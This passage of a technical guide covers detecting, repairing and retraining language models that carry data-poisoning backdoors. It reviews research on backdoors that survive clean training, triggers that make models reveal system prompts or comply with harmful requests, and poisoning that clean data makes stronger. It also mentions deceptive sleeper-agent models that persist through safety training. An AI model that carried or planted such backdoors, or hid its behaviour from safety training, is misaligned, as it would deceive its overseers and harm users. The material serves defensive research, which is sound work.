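| Disabling components | Switches off the parts that carry the backdoor | Triggered inputs and the bad answer they produce |

Pruning and disabling components make similar changes to the model, but they choose their targets differently. A pruning method might remove units that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, on the theory that only a trigger activates them. This requires no knowledge of the backdoor, but an inactive unit may be used for rare but legitimate tasks. CLP, the pruning method that removed the BadBone backdoor, also made the image classifier much less accurate.

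### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

A toy model with two weights shows the difficulty. Its prediction is:

prediction = *w*₁ × *x*₁ + *w*₂ × *x*₂

The input *x*₁ represents the ordinary content, and *x*₂ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose poisoned training left *w*₁ at 1 and *w*₂ at 5. When *x*₁ is 1, the correct answer is 1. The model outputs 1 without the trigger and 6 with it.

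Further training changes *w*₂ in proportion to the error multiplied by *x*₂. In clean examples *x*₂ is always 0, so *w*₂ stays at 5 however many the operator uses. An example that pairs the trigger with the correct answer has an error of 6 − 1 = 5 and an *x*₂ of 1, so training on it lowers *w*₂.

In a real language model every weight serves many purposes, so training on clean data disturbs a backdoor somewhat. Souly and colleagues saw theirs weaken slowly in this way. But the effect is unreliable. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored base models on clean data, and the backdoors still worked. An early example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, whose subtitle describes deceptive language models that "persist through safety training".

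Wen and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on a different task would do better. They used programming examples to teach a model to reveal its system prompt when the input was long enough, then fine-tuned it to sort news articles by topic. Before fine-tuning, the attack's success rate had reached 100% a few tokens past the trigger length. Afterward, long enough inputs still revealed the prompt about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one that had never had the backdoor, so the problem didn't show in its accuracy.

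Training on examples that pair the trigger with the correct answer may also fail if there are too few of them. In another experiment, the team mixed 100 such examples into the original training data. Attack success fell to 78% when the trigger was one exact length, but only to 95% when it was any length above a threshold. This was a harder test than repairing a model afterwards, because the poison was in the same training data.

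### Unlearning the poisoned examples

Unlearning seems the natural remedy once traceback has produced a list of poisoned examples. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods in the best case, where the list is complete. Each method could use up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The tests covered an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews. In the backdoor tests, 1.5% of the training examples were poisoned.

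None of the methods matched retraining without the poison. Their success varied with the type of attack, as when an attacker poisoned 2.5% of the images simply to make the classifier less accurate:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 69.6% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.2% |
| Training continued on the remaining data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which uses one model to teach another | 84.2% |
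| Last layers trained further on the remaining data | 63.8% |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 43.3% |
| Training reversed on the poisoned examples | 10%, the same as guessing |

Continued training recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it typically failed against targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. Reversing the training on the poisoned examples helped the image classifier against targeted attacks but was much less useful for GPT-2. An operator therefore can't assume that a method that worked on another model will work on theirs.

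Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of ordinary ones, so undoing them takes more steps than the budget allows. The second is that poisoned examples move the weights in a direction at right angles to the one that clean examples affect, much as clean data cannot change *w*₂ in the toy model. Experiments with simple linear models support both explanations, but they do not establish that either holds in a large language model.

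The study also found that a popular check on unlearning can give a false pass. The check tests whether the model still responds to the deleted examples as it does to training data, and most unlearning methods did well on it. But when the team added faint random noise to some training examples, the model's gradients still reflected that noise after unlearning, so the examples had left traces that the check missed.

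Later work has qualified these findings but not overturned them. *MUBox* (2025), which also tested unlearning with the poison already identified, found that results depended heavily on the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved an image classifier's accuracy when forgetting 2,500 mislabelled images but not when forgetting 5,000.

Operators rarely have a complete list of the poisoned examples. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents an unlearning method for cases where only some of the poison has been found. It builds on a technique that weakens the weights most important to the deleted examples, and it reduced that technique's average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) showed that removing only part of the planted data can itself set off the harm.

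### Backdoor Attribution

Much of the recent work tries to find the parts of the model that carry the backdoor, instead of making the model forget examples. The idea goes back at least to *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), which replaced the output of one module at a time with that module's average output on inputs without the trigger, to see how this affected the backdoor.

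Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, applied a similar approach to attention heads. A head is one of the many small parts of a model that work in parallel and determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. The two models in the study have roughly a thousand heads each. The method finds the responsible ones in three steps:

1. Run 96 triggered inputs through the model and record each head's average activity.
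2. Run ordinary inputs, replace one head's activity with that average, and measure how much more probable the bad answer becomes.
3. Switch off the highest-scoring heads and check whether the trigger still works.

If the bad answer has *m* tokens, the score in step 2 is:

score = *P*(bad answer, head replaced)^(1/*m*) − *P*(bad answer, head unchanged)^(1/*m*)

The exponent turns the probability of the whole answer into a typical probability per token, so long answers don't automatically score lower. Suppose replacing one head raises the probability of a four-token answer from 0.0001 to 0.0081. The typical probability per token rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so the head scores 0.2. The most influential head in one of the Llama models scored about 0.2.

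The team also added up the average activity of the top 32 heads to make a "backdoor vector", which they subtracted from the model's internal activity at a single layer. They tested both repairs on three backdoors. The table gives the attack success rate before and after:

| Model | Planted behaviour | Before | 32 heads off | Vector subtracted at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Wrong news category | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
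| Llama 2 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 | Complying with harmful requests | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | Wrong news category | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Complying with harmful requests | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% |

The study's headline claim, that switching off about 3% of the heads cuts attack success by over 90%, holds in two of the six cases. For the fixed refusal in Qwen, switching off 32 heads worked less well than switching off 16. Subtracting the vector worked better in five cases. Vectors made from randomly chosen heads lowered the success rate by at most about 10 percentage points, so the method had found something specific to the backdoor. But this is closer to containment than to repair, because the backdoor is still in the weights and the operator has to subtract the vector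 every time the model runs.

The preprint gives no figure for any loss of the model's normal ability. The abstract of the version accepted at ICML 2026, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, repeats the main claims and doesn't give one either.

### Counting good answers

A LessWrong post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, measured that effect. Its author repeated the fixed-refusal experiments on both models with prompts that hadn't appeared in training. The study by Yu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained an exact refusal sentence, so a model that changed "I am sorry" to "We are sorry" and still refused would count as repaired. The author instead used another language model to sort every answer as good, strange, wrong or a refusal. Its labels matched the author's own on 256 of 280 answers.

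With 32 heads switched off, Llama 2 produced the exact refusal sentence for about 65% of triggered prompts, but it still refused about 99% of them in some form. Switching off the heads changed almost nothing except the wording of the refusal.

The vector did achieve something. To measure how much, the post compares good answers to triggered prompts with the share of good answers the model would normally give:

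remaining effect of the trigger = 1 − good answers after the repair ÷ good answers expected normally

| | Llama 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers expected normally | 65.6% | 73.8% |
| Good answers to triggered prompts after the repair | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| Remaining effect of the trigger | 54% | 72% |

Subtracting the vector removed about 95% of the backdoor in Llama 2 and 75% in Qwen when measured by the exact sentence, but 46% and 28% when measured by good answers. The exact-sentence measure also favoured the wrong layer in Llama 2. It favoured layer 20, where 69.5% of the answers were a slightly shorter refusal, although subtracting the vector at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers.

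Switching off heads also worsened responses to ordinary prompts. Qwen's answers began to get worse once two heads were off, before the backdoor had weakened much, and with more heads off it started refusing harmless requests. The author found no number of heads in either model that substantially weakened the backdoor without harming ordinary responses.

This is one person's reproduction on two fairly old, small models, and it covers only the fixed refusal. But the criticism of the measure applies more widely. In the news experiment, an attack counts as successful only if the model names the attacker's category, so a model that answered with nonsense would also look repaired. For harmful requests, a model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%.

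### Parts that serve more than one purpose

Ordinary answers may suffer because the backdoor uses parts of the model that also help produce them. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined models of 1 billion to 24 billion parameters that had learned during pretraining to switch language in response to a trigger. Some of the attention heads that processed the trigger also normally controlled the output language. The overlap, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two groups combined, was between 0.18 and 0.43. For two groups of ten heads, that would mean between three and six in common. Switching off the shared heads would therefore probably also affect the model's ordinary choice of language.

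A part can also look responsible without controlling the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a backdoor that made a model answer in French, and ranked internal features (recurring patterns of activity) by their estimated contribution. Three features near the end of an 8-billion-parameter model ranked highly on 68% to 92% of prompts. Disabling all three did not suppress the French answers; their rate rose slightly, from 71% to 77%. Features this late in the model may help write French without affecting whether the model uses it.

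### Removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

Locating the responsible attention heads by comparing triggered and ordinary inputs requires knowing the trigger. A scan may find it, since Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered working triggers from most of their fixed-phrase models. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, note that most existing defences suit only certain types of trigger or need an additional clean model. Their method looks for heads that behave unusually alike, which they found to be a sign that a trigger is active.

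The strongest recent result comes from *Backdoor Collapse* (2026), presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL. In its method, the defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger in the suspect model. This makes the model's internal responses to the known and unknown triggers more similar. The defender then fine-tunes the model to answer normally when the known trigger appears, which should also remove the unknown backdoor. Average attack success fell to 4.41% across several benchmarks and types of backdoor, while accuracy and usefulness on ordinary tasks stayed within 0.5% of the original model's.

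If that result holds up, it removes the main obstacle to repair, which is that operators rarely know the trigger. It is also a considerable improvement on the methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, which failed even with a full list of the poisoned data. But 4.41% is only the attack success rate. Given the LessWrong reproduction, an operator would also want to know how many of the triggered answers were good. The method also adds a backdoor to a production model, so the operator has to confirm that the second step removed both the added backdoor and the original.

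### Testing a repair

A repair that works on the known trigger may leave others in place. If poisoned data had taught the toy model a second trigger with its own weight, *w*₃, examples of the first trigger would correct *w*₂ but not *w*₃. An attacker can plant several triggers, and models also generalize from a planted trigger to related phrases. In the LessWrong reproduction, the backdoored model reacted to phrases similar in meaning to the planted one, and the model that Hughes and colleagues trained with Joe Biden's name as the trigger also reacted to Barack Obama's.

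The operator should therefore test more than the original failing requests. They could also try shortened and reworded triggers, related names and subjects, and the same request at different lengths. Wen and colleagues note that a defender who considers length a possible trigger can easily test for it by giving the model similar inputs of different lengths and looking for an abrupt change. The operator should also test ordinary requests, and a person or a separate model has to judge whether the answers are good.

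A relearning test checks whether a backdoor has gone or is merely suppressed. The operator briefly trains a copy of the repaired model on poisoned examples and counts how many it takes for the backdoor to return. The same training on a comparable clean model provides a baseline. If the clean model needs 80 examples and the repaired one needs five, most of the backdoor was probably still there. Fine-tuning a copy on harmless data is also useful, since a later routine update might undo the repair by accident. Neither the *Backdoor Attribution* preprint nor the LessWrong reproduction includes a relearning test, and the abstract of *Backdoor Collapse* doesn't mention one, so it is unclear whether these repairs would survive the next round of fine-tuning.

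### What makes a repair easier

An operator who has found the poisoned examples knows the trigger and the planted answer. They can pair the trigger with correct answers for fine-tuning, use the triggered inputs to find the responsible heads, and hold back some of those inputs for the final test. Even an incomplete list of the poisoned examples helps with all three.

A clean earlier copy of the model is more useful still. It can generate the correct answers to the triggered prompts, so people don't have to write them. The operator can also compare its answers with the repaired model's to check whether the repair has damaged the model. Subtracting its weights from the faulty model's shows which parts changed, which narrows the search for those responsible. But an operator who has such a copy would often do better to go back to it than to attempt a repair.

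### Faults that a weight repair can't fix

If the cause is a system prompt, a chat template, a retrieved document or a bug in the serving software, the weights are sound and the operator should leave them alone. Fine-tuning a model to resist one bad template might hide the symptom, but it would leave the template in place for the next model and could make the current model worse at following legitimate instructions.

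The same probably applies to backdoors in a model's architecture, the code that defines how its parts fit together. This code often comes in the same download as the weights, so a swap test that replaces the whole package could easily lead the operator to blame the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* describes a detector that can trace an alert to the word that caused it, and for one model it identified the right word in 499 of 500 cases. This helps with blocking inputs, but removing the cause means replacing the code, which could keep altering the model's internal activity whatever the weights are.

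An adapter that the operator hasn't merged into the base model is easier to deal with, because deleting its file removes everything it added. If someone altered the weights after training, the operator should restore the final checkpoint from training, since any repair would only approximate it.

In the remaining cases, training itself produced the fault, through poisoned data, a tampered job or a faulty base model. Repairing the weights can make sense in all three, but it fixes only the current copy of the model. The next training job will reproduce the fault unless the operator also removes its cause by cleaning the dataset, closing the intruder's access to the training system or dropping the supplier's model.

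## When is retraining necessary, and from what point?

Retraining is necessary when training produced the fault and the operator can't rely on a repair of the weights. It should start from the last trusted copy of the model from before the cause of the fault was introduced. For most operators, that means repeating a fine-tuning job. Only developers who find poison in their own pretraining text may have to go back further.

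| Diagnosis | Remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty prompt, chat template or serving software | Restore or correct the faulty part | The weights are sound |
| Poisoned document | Delete it and its copies, then rebuild the index | The model read the falsehood but didn't learn it |
| Bad adapter | Detach it, or reload the base model if someone merged the two | The original base model is sound |
| Weights altered after training | Restore the verified final checkpoint | Training produced sound weights |
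| Tampered fine-tuning job | Repeat the approved job from a clean base model | The approved data and code are sound |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Clean the data and repeat fine-tuning from a clean base model | The base model never met the poison |
| Faulty base model | Change the base model and repeat all fine-tuning | Every model built on it may have the same fault |
| Poisoned pretraining text | Clean the text, restart pretraining from before the poison entered, and repeat all later stages | Checkpoints from before that point are clean |

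The search index needs rebuilding because it stores a numerical version of each document, called an embedding, which can remain after someone deletes the original file. The Coalition for Secure AI advises operators to rebuild the embeddings after removing poisoned data. An operator who replaces the base model should be wary of another version from the same supplier, which may have learned from the same text.

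Sometimes the diagnosis has already produced a replacement model. The firm in the Meridian case reran its approved training job three times, and none of the resulting models had the fault, so it could put one of them into service once that model passes the final checks.

### Does every poisoned model need rebuilding from the start?

Recovering from poisoned training data may not require retraining from scratch, although people often say it does. There is a good argument for retraining from scratch when the goal is to delete personal data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) calls it the most straightforward way to guarantee that a model has forgotten someone's data, meaning that the data has no influence at all on the weights. The paper excludes poisoning because it requires less, since the operator only has to undo the damage.

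A cheaper repair can sometimes meet that lower standard. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of models that summarise documents, for instance to make the summaries toxic or factually wrong. They used influence functions to find the examples with the largest effect, checked those for suspicious content, and reversed the training on them. This recovered 85.3% of the models' normal behaviour on average, at a sixth to a quarter of the cost of full retraining. Recovery fell to 78–82% against attackers who tried to evade the method.

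These attacks had no trigger, so an operator could judge the repair by reading ordinary summaries. Ordinary outputs don't show whether a backdoor remains, and unlearning has often failed to remove one. Recovering 85% may be enough for a slightly biased summariser but not for an agent that leaks private files.

The case for retraining from scratch is strongest when poison has been in the pretraining text from early on and no repair works. Even then, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model can get a clean model by switching to a sound base model, without repeating any pretraining.

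### Where to restart pretraining

Suppose poison first entered 70% of the way through pretraining, and the developer kept a checkpoint from just before that point. Restarting there repeats 30% of the run. The developer must also repeat fine-tuning and preference training, because those stages built on the poisoned weights. If *c* is the position of the checkpoint, the cost is:

cost of restarting = (1 − *c*) × cost of pretraining + cost of all later stages

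If pretraining cost $10 million and the later stages $1 million, restarting 70% of the way through pretraining costs $3 million + $1 million = $4 million, compared with $11 million for starting from scratch. If the nearest earlier checkpoint is at 50%, the cost rises to $6 million. Such gaps between the desired restart point and the nearest checkpoint are likely because, as *Revisiting the Past* (2025) notes, developers typically keep only a handful of checkpoints from training a large language model.

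The developer rarely knows exactly when the poison entered. A checkpoint search finds when the fault became visible, but the first bad examples may have arrived much earlier. Suppose the fault first appears at 70%, and the developer estimates that the first poison entered:

- between 60% and 70% of the way through, with a probability of 50%;
- between 50% and 60%, with a probability of 30%;
- between 40% and 50%, with a probability of 15%;
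- before 40%, with a probability of 5%.

If the developer restarts too late, the checkpoint already contains some poison. Assume that the fault then returns and the developer has to start again from the beginning. Leaving out the later stages, the expected cost as a share of one full pretraining run is:

expected cost = share repeated + chance of restarting too late × 100%

| Restart from | Share repeated | Chance of restarting too late | Expected cost |
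|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 5% | 65% |
| The beginning | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The best choice is the checkpoint at 40%, even though the poison most probably entered after 60%. The calculation is cautious, because a few early examples may not be enough to form a backdoor. A developer who has found the bad documents and recorded the order of the training data can look up where the first one appeared, though any they haven't found could have appeared earlier.

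### Poison scattered through the whole run

An early checkpoint helps only if the poison arrived late. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, calculated how much of a run a developer must repeat to remove *m* examples scattered through it at random. Even with a checkpoint immediately before the first of them, the average is about:

share to repeat = *m* ÷ (*m* + 1)

If poisoned examples are scattered at random through the training data, restarting from the last checkpoint before the first one means repeating, on average, about 50% of the run for one example and 95% for 20. For the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues scattered through their pretraining data, the figure is 99.6%, so using a checkpoint would save almost no training. Restarting partway makes more sense when the poison came in a batch, such as a new collection of web pages that the developer added late in the run.

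The study also measured this in short training runs. With a 160-million-parameter model, removing a block of examples from late in training required repeating 41% of the run, and removing a block of the same size from the middle required repeating 80%. Removing 5% of the examples at random required repeating the whole run. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the repeat after a random removal took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. The study was about data deletion, but the same calculation applies to removing poisoned examples.

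### Sharded training

Developers can prepare for removals by limiting how much of a model each example can affect. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. Split the data into separate parts, called shards, and train a separate model on each.
2. Split each shard into slices. Add them to the training one at a time, saving a checkpoint before each.
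3. Have all the models vote on each answer.
4. To remove an example, find its shard and retrain only that shard's model, starting from the checkpoint saved before the example's slice.

With *S* shards and *R* slices in each, removing one example can be up to (*R* + 1) × *S* ÷ 2 times faster than retraining everything. For 20 shards of 50 slices each, that is up to 510 times faster.

Measured savings were much smaller because several removals usually affect several shards. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for eight removals from a set of shopping records, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a harder image task, it was only 1.36 times faster for 39 removals, and accuracy fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from an already trained model reduced the accuracy loss considerably.

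Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many removals as shards. With 20 shards, the limit is about 60 removals, so sharding would save no time if 250 scattered poisoned documents had to be removed. But they also suggest grouping together data that is likely to need removal. An operator worried about poisoning could therefore give each supplier its own shard, so that dropping a dishonest supplier would affect only one model.

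SISA suits large language models poorly. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, calls it "not very practical" for them because of the computation and memory needed to save, retrain and run so many models. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) calculates that with *n* models, each answer takes *n* times as much computation. With 20 models, removing one example would on average require repeating only 2.5% of the original training, but every answer would take 20 times as much computation. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) adds that using more shards makes the combined model perform worse, because the models trained on separate shards differ more from one another.

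Sharding is more promising for fine-tuning because the parts can be small adapters on a shared base model. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) takes roughly this approach. The method assumes that only fine-tuning data will need to be removed, so it doesn't help if the base model is poisoned.

### How retraining can restore the fault

Retraining can reproduce the fault if the data is still poisoned or the entry point is still open. A supplier that is still delivering bad examples, for instance, will poison a cleaned dataset again at the next update. The operator should therefore close the entry point, then clean the data, and only then retrain.

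Incomplete cleaning causes a similar problem. Schoepf and Foster point out that if an operator removes only the poison already identified and retrains from scratch, the remaining poison will still harm the new model. Full retraining guarantees only that the model hasn't learned from the examples the operator removed.

Adding clean data can make the remaining poison more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned only on these lists never answered in German. Another copy, fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

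According to the researchers, "Michael" appeared in every poisoned example, so the model had no reason to connect the German with the name rather than the task. The ordinary lists provided the contrast. The effect also occurred with visible poison. After training on 600 examples with outdated bird names, a model gave 19th-century answers to Michael 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples with current names raised this to 71.9%.

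When Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, German answers peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison, and fell to zero when all or none of the lists were poisoned. Replacing part of a heavily poisoned dataset with clean examples could therefore, in principle, strengthen a backdoor. They didn't test cleaning, though, and most of the attacks described earlier used much lower shares, where removing poison should usually help. Their results matter more for testing, because fine-tuning a model on a suspicious batch alone may not reveal the poisoning. The operator should test the batch mixed with the ordinary data it would accompany.

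### SAGE

An operator who has traced a failure usually has a few confirmed poisoned examples and needs to find the others before retraining. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation. Many earlier methods need between 100 and 10,000 examples that someone has verified as clean, which takes a lot of work when the poison is hard to see. The paper cites a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned images with subtle changes and correct labels.

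SAGE used only 22 verified images in its main tests on CIFAR-10. Two were poisoned and 20 were clean, two from each of the ten categories. It works as follows:

1. Train a separate network on another set of images, CIFAR-100, to turn each image into a list of 256 numbers. The training gives images of the same kind similar lists.
2. Measure how similar each image in the suspect dataset is to each of the 22 verified ones.
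3. Give every verified image a weight that rises steeply with its similarity, and calculate the poisoned images' share of the total weight.
4. Remove the suspect image if that share is at least one half.

The score in step 3 is:

poison score = Σ exp(τ × similarity to each poisoned image) ÷ Σ exp(τ × similarity to each verified image)

τ sets how steeply the weights rise with similarity. Suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned images and 0.5 to all 20 clean ones. The poisoned images have a combined weight of about 16,206 and the clean ones about 2,968, so the score is 0.85 and SAGE removes the image. If its similarity to the poisoned images were only 0.7, the score would be 0.42 and SAGE would keep the image.

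The team first tested SAGE against triggerless attacks, which make a classifier mislabel one chosen image. They poisoned 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. SAGE found at least 480 of them on average and discarded no more than 2% of the dataset, although 35% to 51% of the discarded images were clean. After retraining, the attacks succeeded in 0% to 5% of trials, compared with 15% to 100% without cleaning. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned ones, but the attack success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

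The results were worse for backdoors, even though the team retrained from scratch after cleaning:

| Backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 | Success without cleaning | Success after SAGE and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% |

Another method, FLARE, reduced attack success rates to 10% or less in all four cases, but the resulting classifiers were right only about half the time. SAGE kept accuracy at 93% or higher.

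SAGE discarded several times as many clean images when the team picked the verified clean images at random instead of taking two from each category. They didn't test what happens if a verified "clean" image is actually poisoned, or if an attacker deliberately varies the poisoned images.

No one appears to have tested SAGE on language models. Han and colleagues used only images, and say that other kinds of data would need a separate evaluation. A version for text would need a different network in step 1, one that places poisoned conversations closer to each other than to clean ones on the same subject.

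### Choosing between a patch and retraining

When both a patch and retraining are possible, the operator can compare their expected costs. If *p* is the chance that the patch fails and *q* the chance that retraining fails, and each failure causes harm and requires another round of retraining, then:

- cost of patching = patch + *p* × (harm + retraining)
- cost of retraining = retraining + *q* × (harm + retraining)

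Estimates of harm should cover customers and other people as well as the operator's own losses. The cost of retraining should include the cost of keeping the service offline or restricted while the job runs.

Suppose a firm finds poison in its fine-tuning data. Cleaning the data and retraining would cost $300,000. A patch would cost $60,000, a fifth as much, which is within the range Thota and Nilizadeh report. The firm estimates that the patch has a 20% chance of failing and retraining has a 2% chance, and that a failure would cause $2 million in harm.

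- Patching: $60,000 + 0.2 × $2.3 million = $520,000
- Retraining: $300,000 + 0.02 × $2.3 million = $346,000

The firm should retrain, although the patch looks much cheaper at first. The answer depends on the harm:

| Harm if the repair fails | Expected cost of patching | Expected cost of retraining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $160,000 | $310,000 | Patch |
| $2 million | $520,000 | $346,000 | Retrain |
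| $10 million | $2.12 million | $506,000 | Retrain |

With these chances of failure, the two options cost the same when the harm is about $1 million.

The chance that the patch fails is the hardest figure to estimate. At a harm of $2 million, patching is cheaper only if that chance is below 12.4%. The firm could try the same patch on test models with known backdoors of a similar kind. It would need 23 successes in 23 attempts to put the upper limit on the chance of failure just below 12.4%, by the same calculation as for a scanner with no false alarms. Without such evidence, the firm should assume a higher chance of failure.

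A firm can also patch the model first and retrain while the patched version is running. It then pays for both, but the patch has to work for only a few weeks. This makes sense when stopping the service would itself cause harm and the firm can limit what the model is allowed to do until then. If a failure could kill someone, the firm should keep the model offline until it passes every check.

### Before the model returns to service

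The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a gradual return to service, with closer monitoring and approval from the organisation's leaders at key stages. Its framework also calls for tests of robustness, bias and performance before the full launch. For a model that had a fault in its weights, the operator should do the following:

1. **Check that the entry point is closed.** Send a harmless marked example by the route the poison took and see whether the new controls stop it. Replace any passwords and keys that an intruder could have copied.
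2. **Repeat the failing requests.** Use the original settings and the complete system, including the chat template, adapters and retrieval. Even 299 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%.
3. **Try variations.** Test related triggers and judge the quality of the answers, as after a weight repair.
4. **Test ordinary work.** Compare quality and refusals with results from before the incident, using a version that didn't have the fault.
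5. **Look for leftover poison.** Run the data search again on the cleaned dataset, and check whether the new model reproduces any of the known bad examples.
6. **Fix the files in place.** Hash and sign the exact files that passed these tests, and confirm that the server loads those files.
7. **Start with a small share of users.** Decide beforehand which results would make the operator withdraw the model, and keep a safe fallback ready.

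A larger trial is more likely to reveal rare faults. If a fault affects one in 10,000 requests, the operator needs about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service with a million requests a day would reach that number in three days by sending 1% of them to the new model. The trial can't reveal a backdoor if none of those requests contains the trigger, so the operator should continue the closer monitoring after the full launch.
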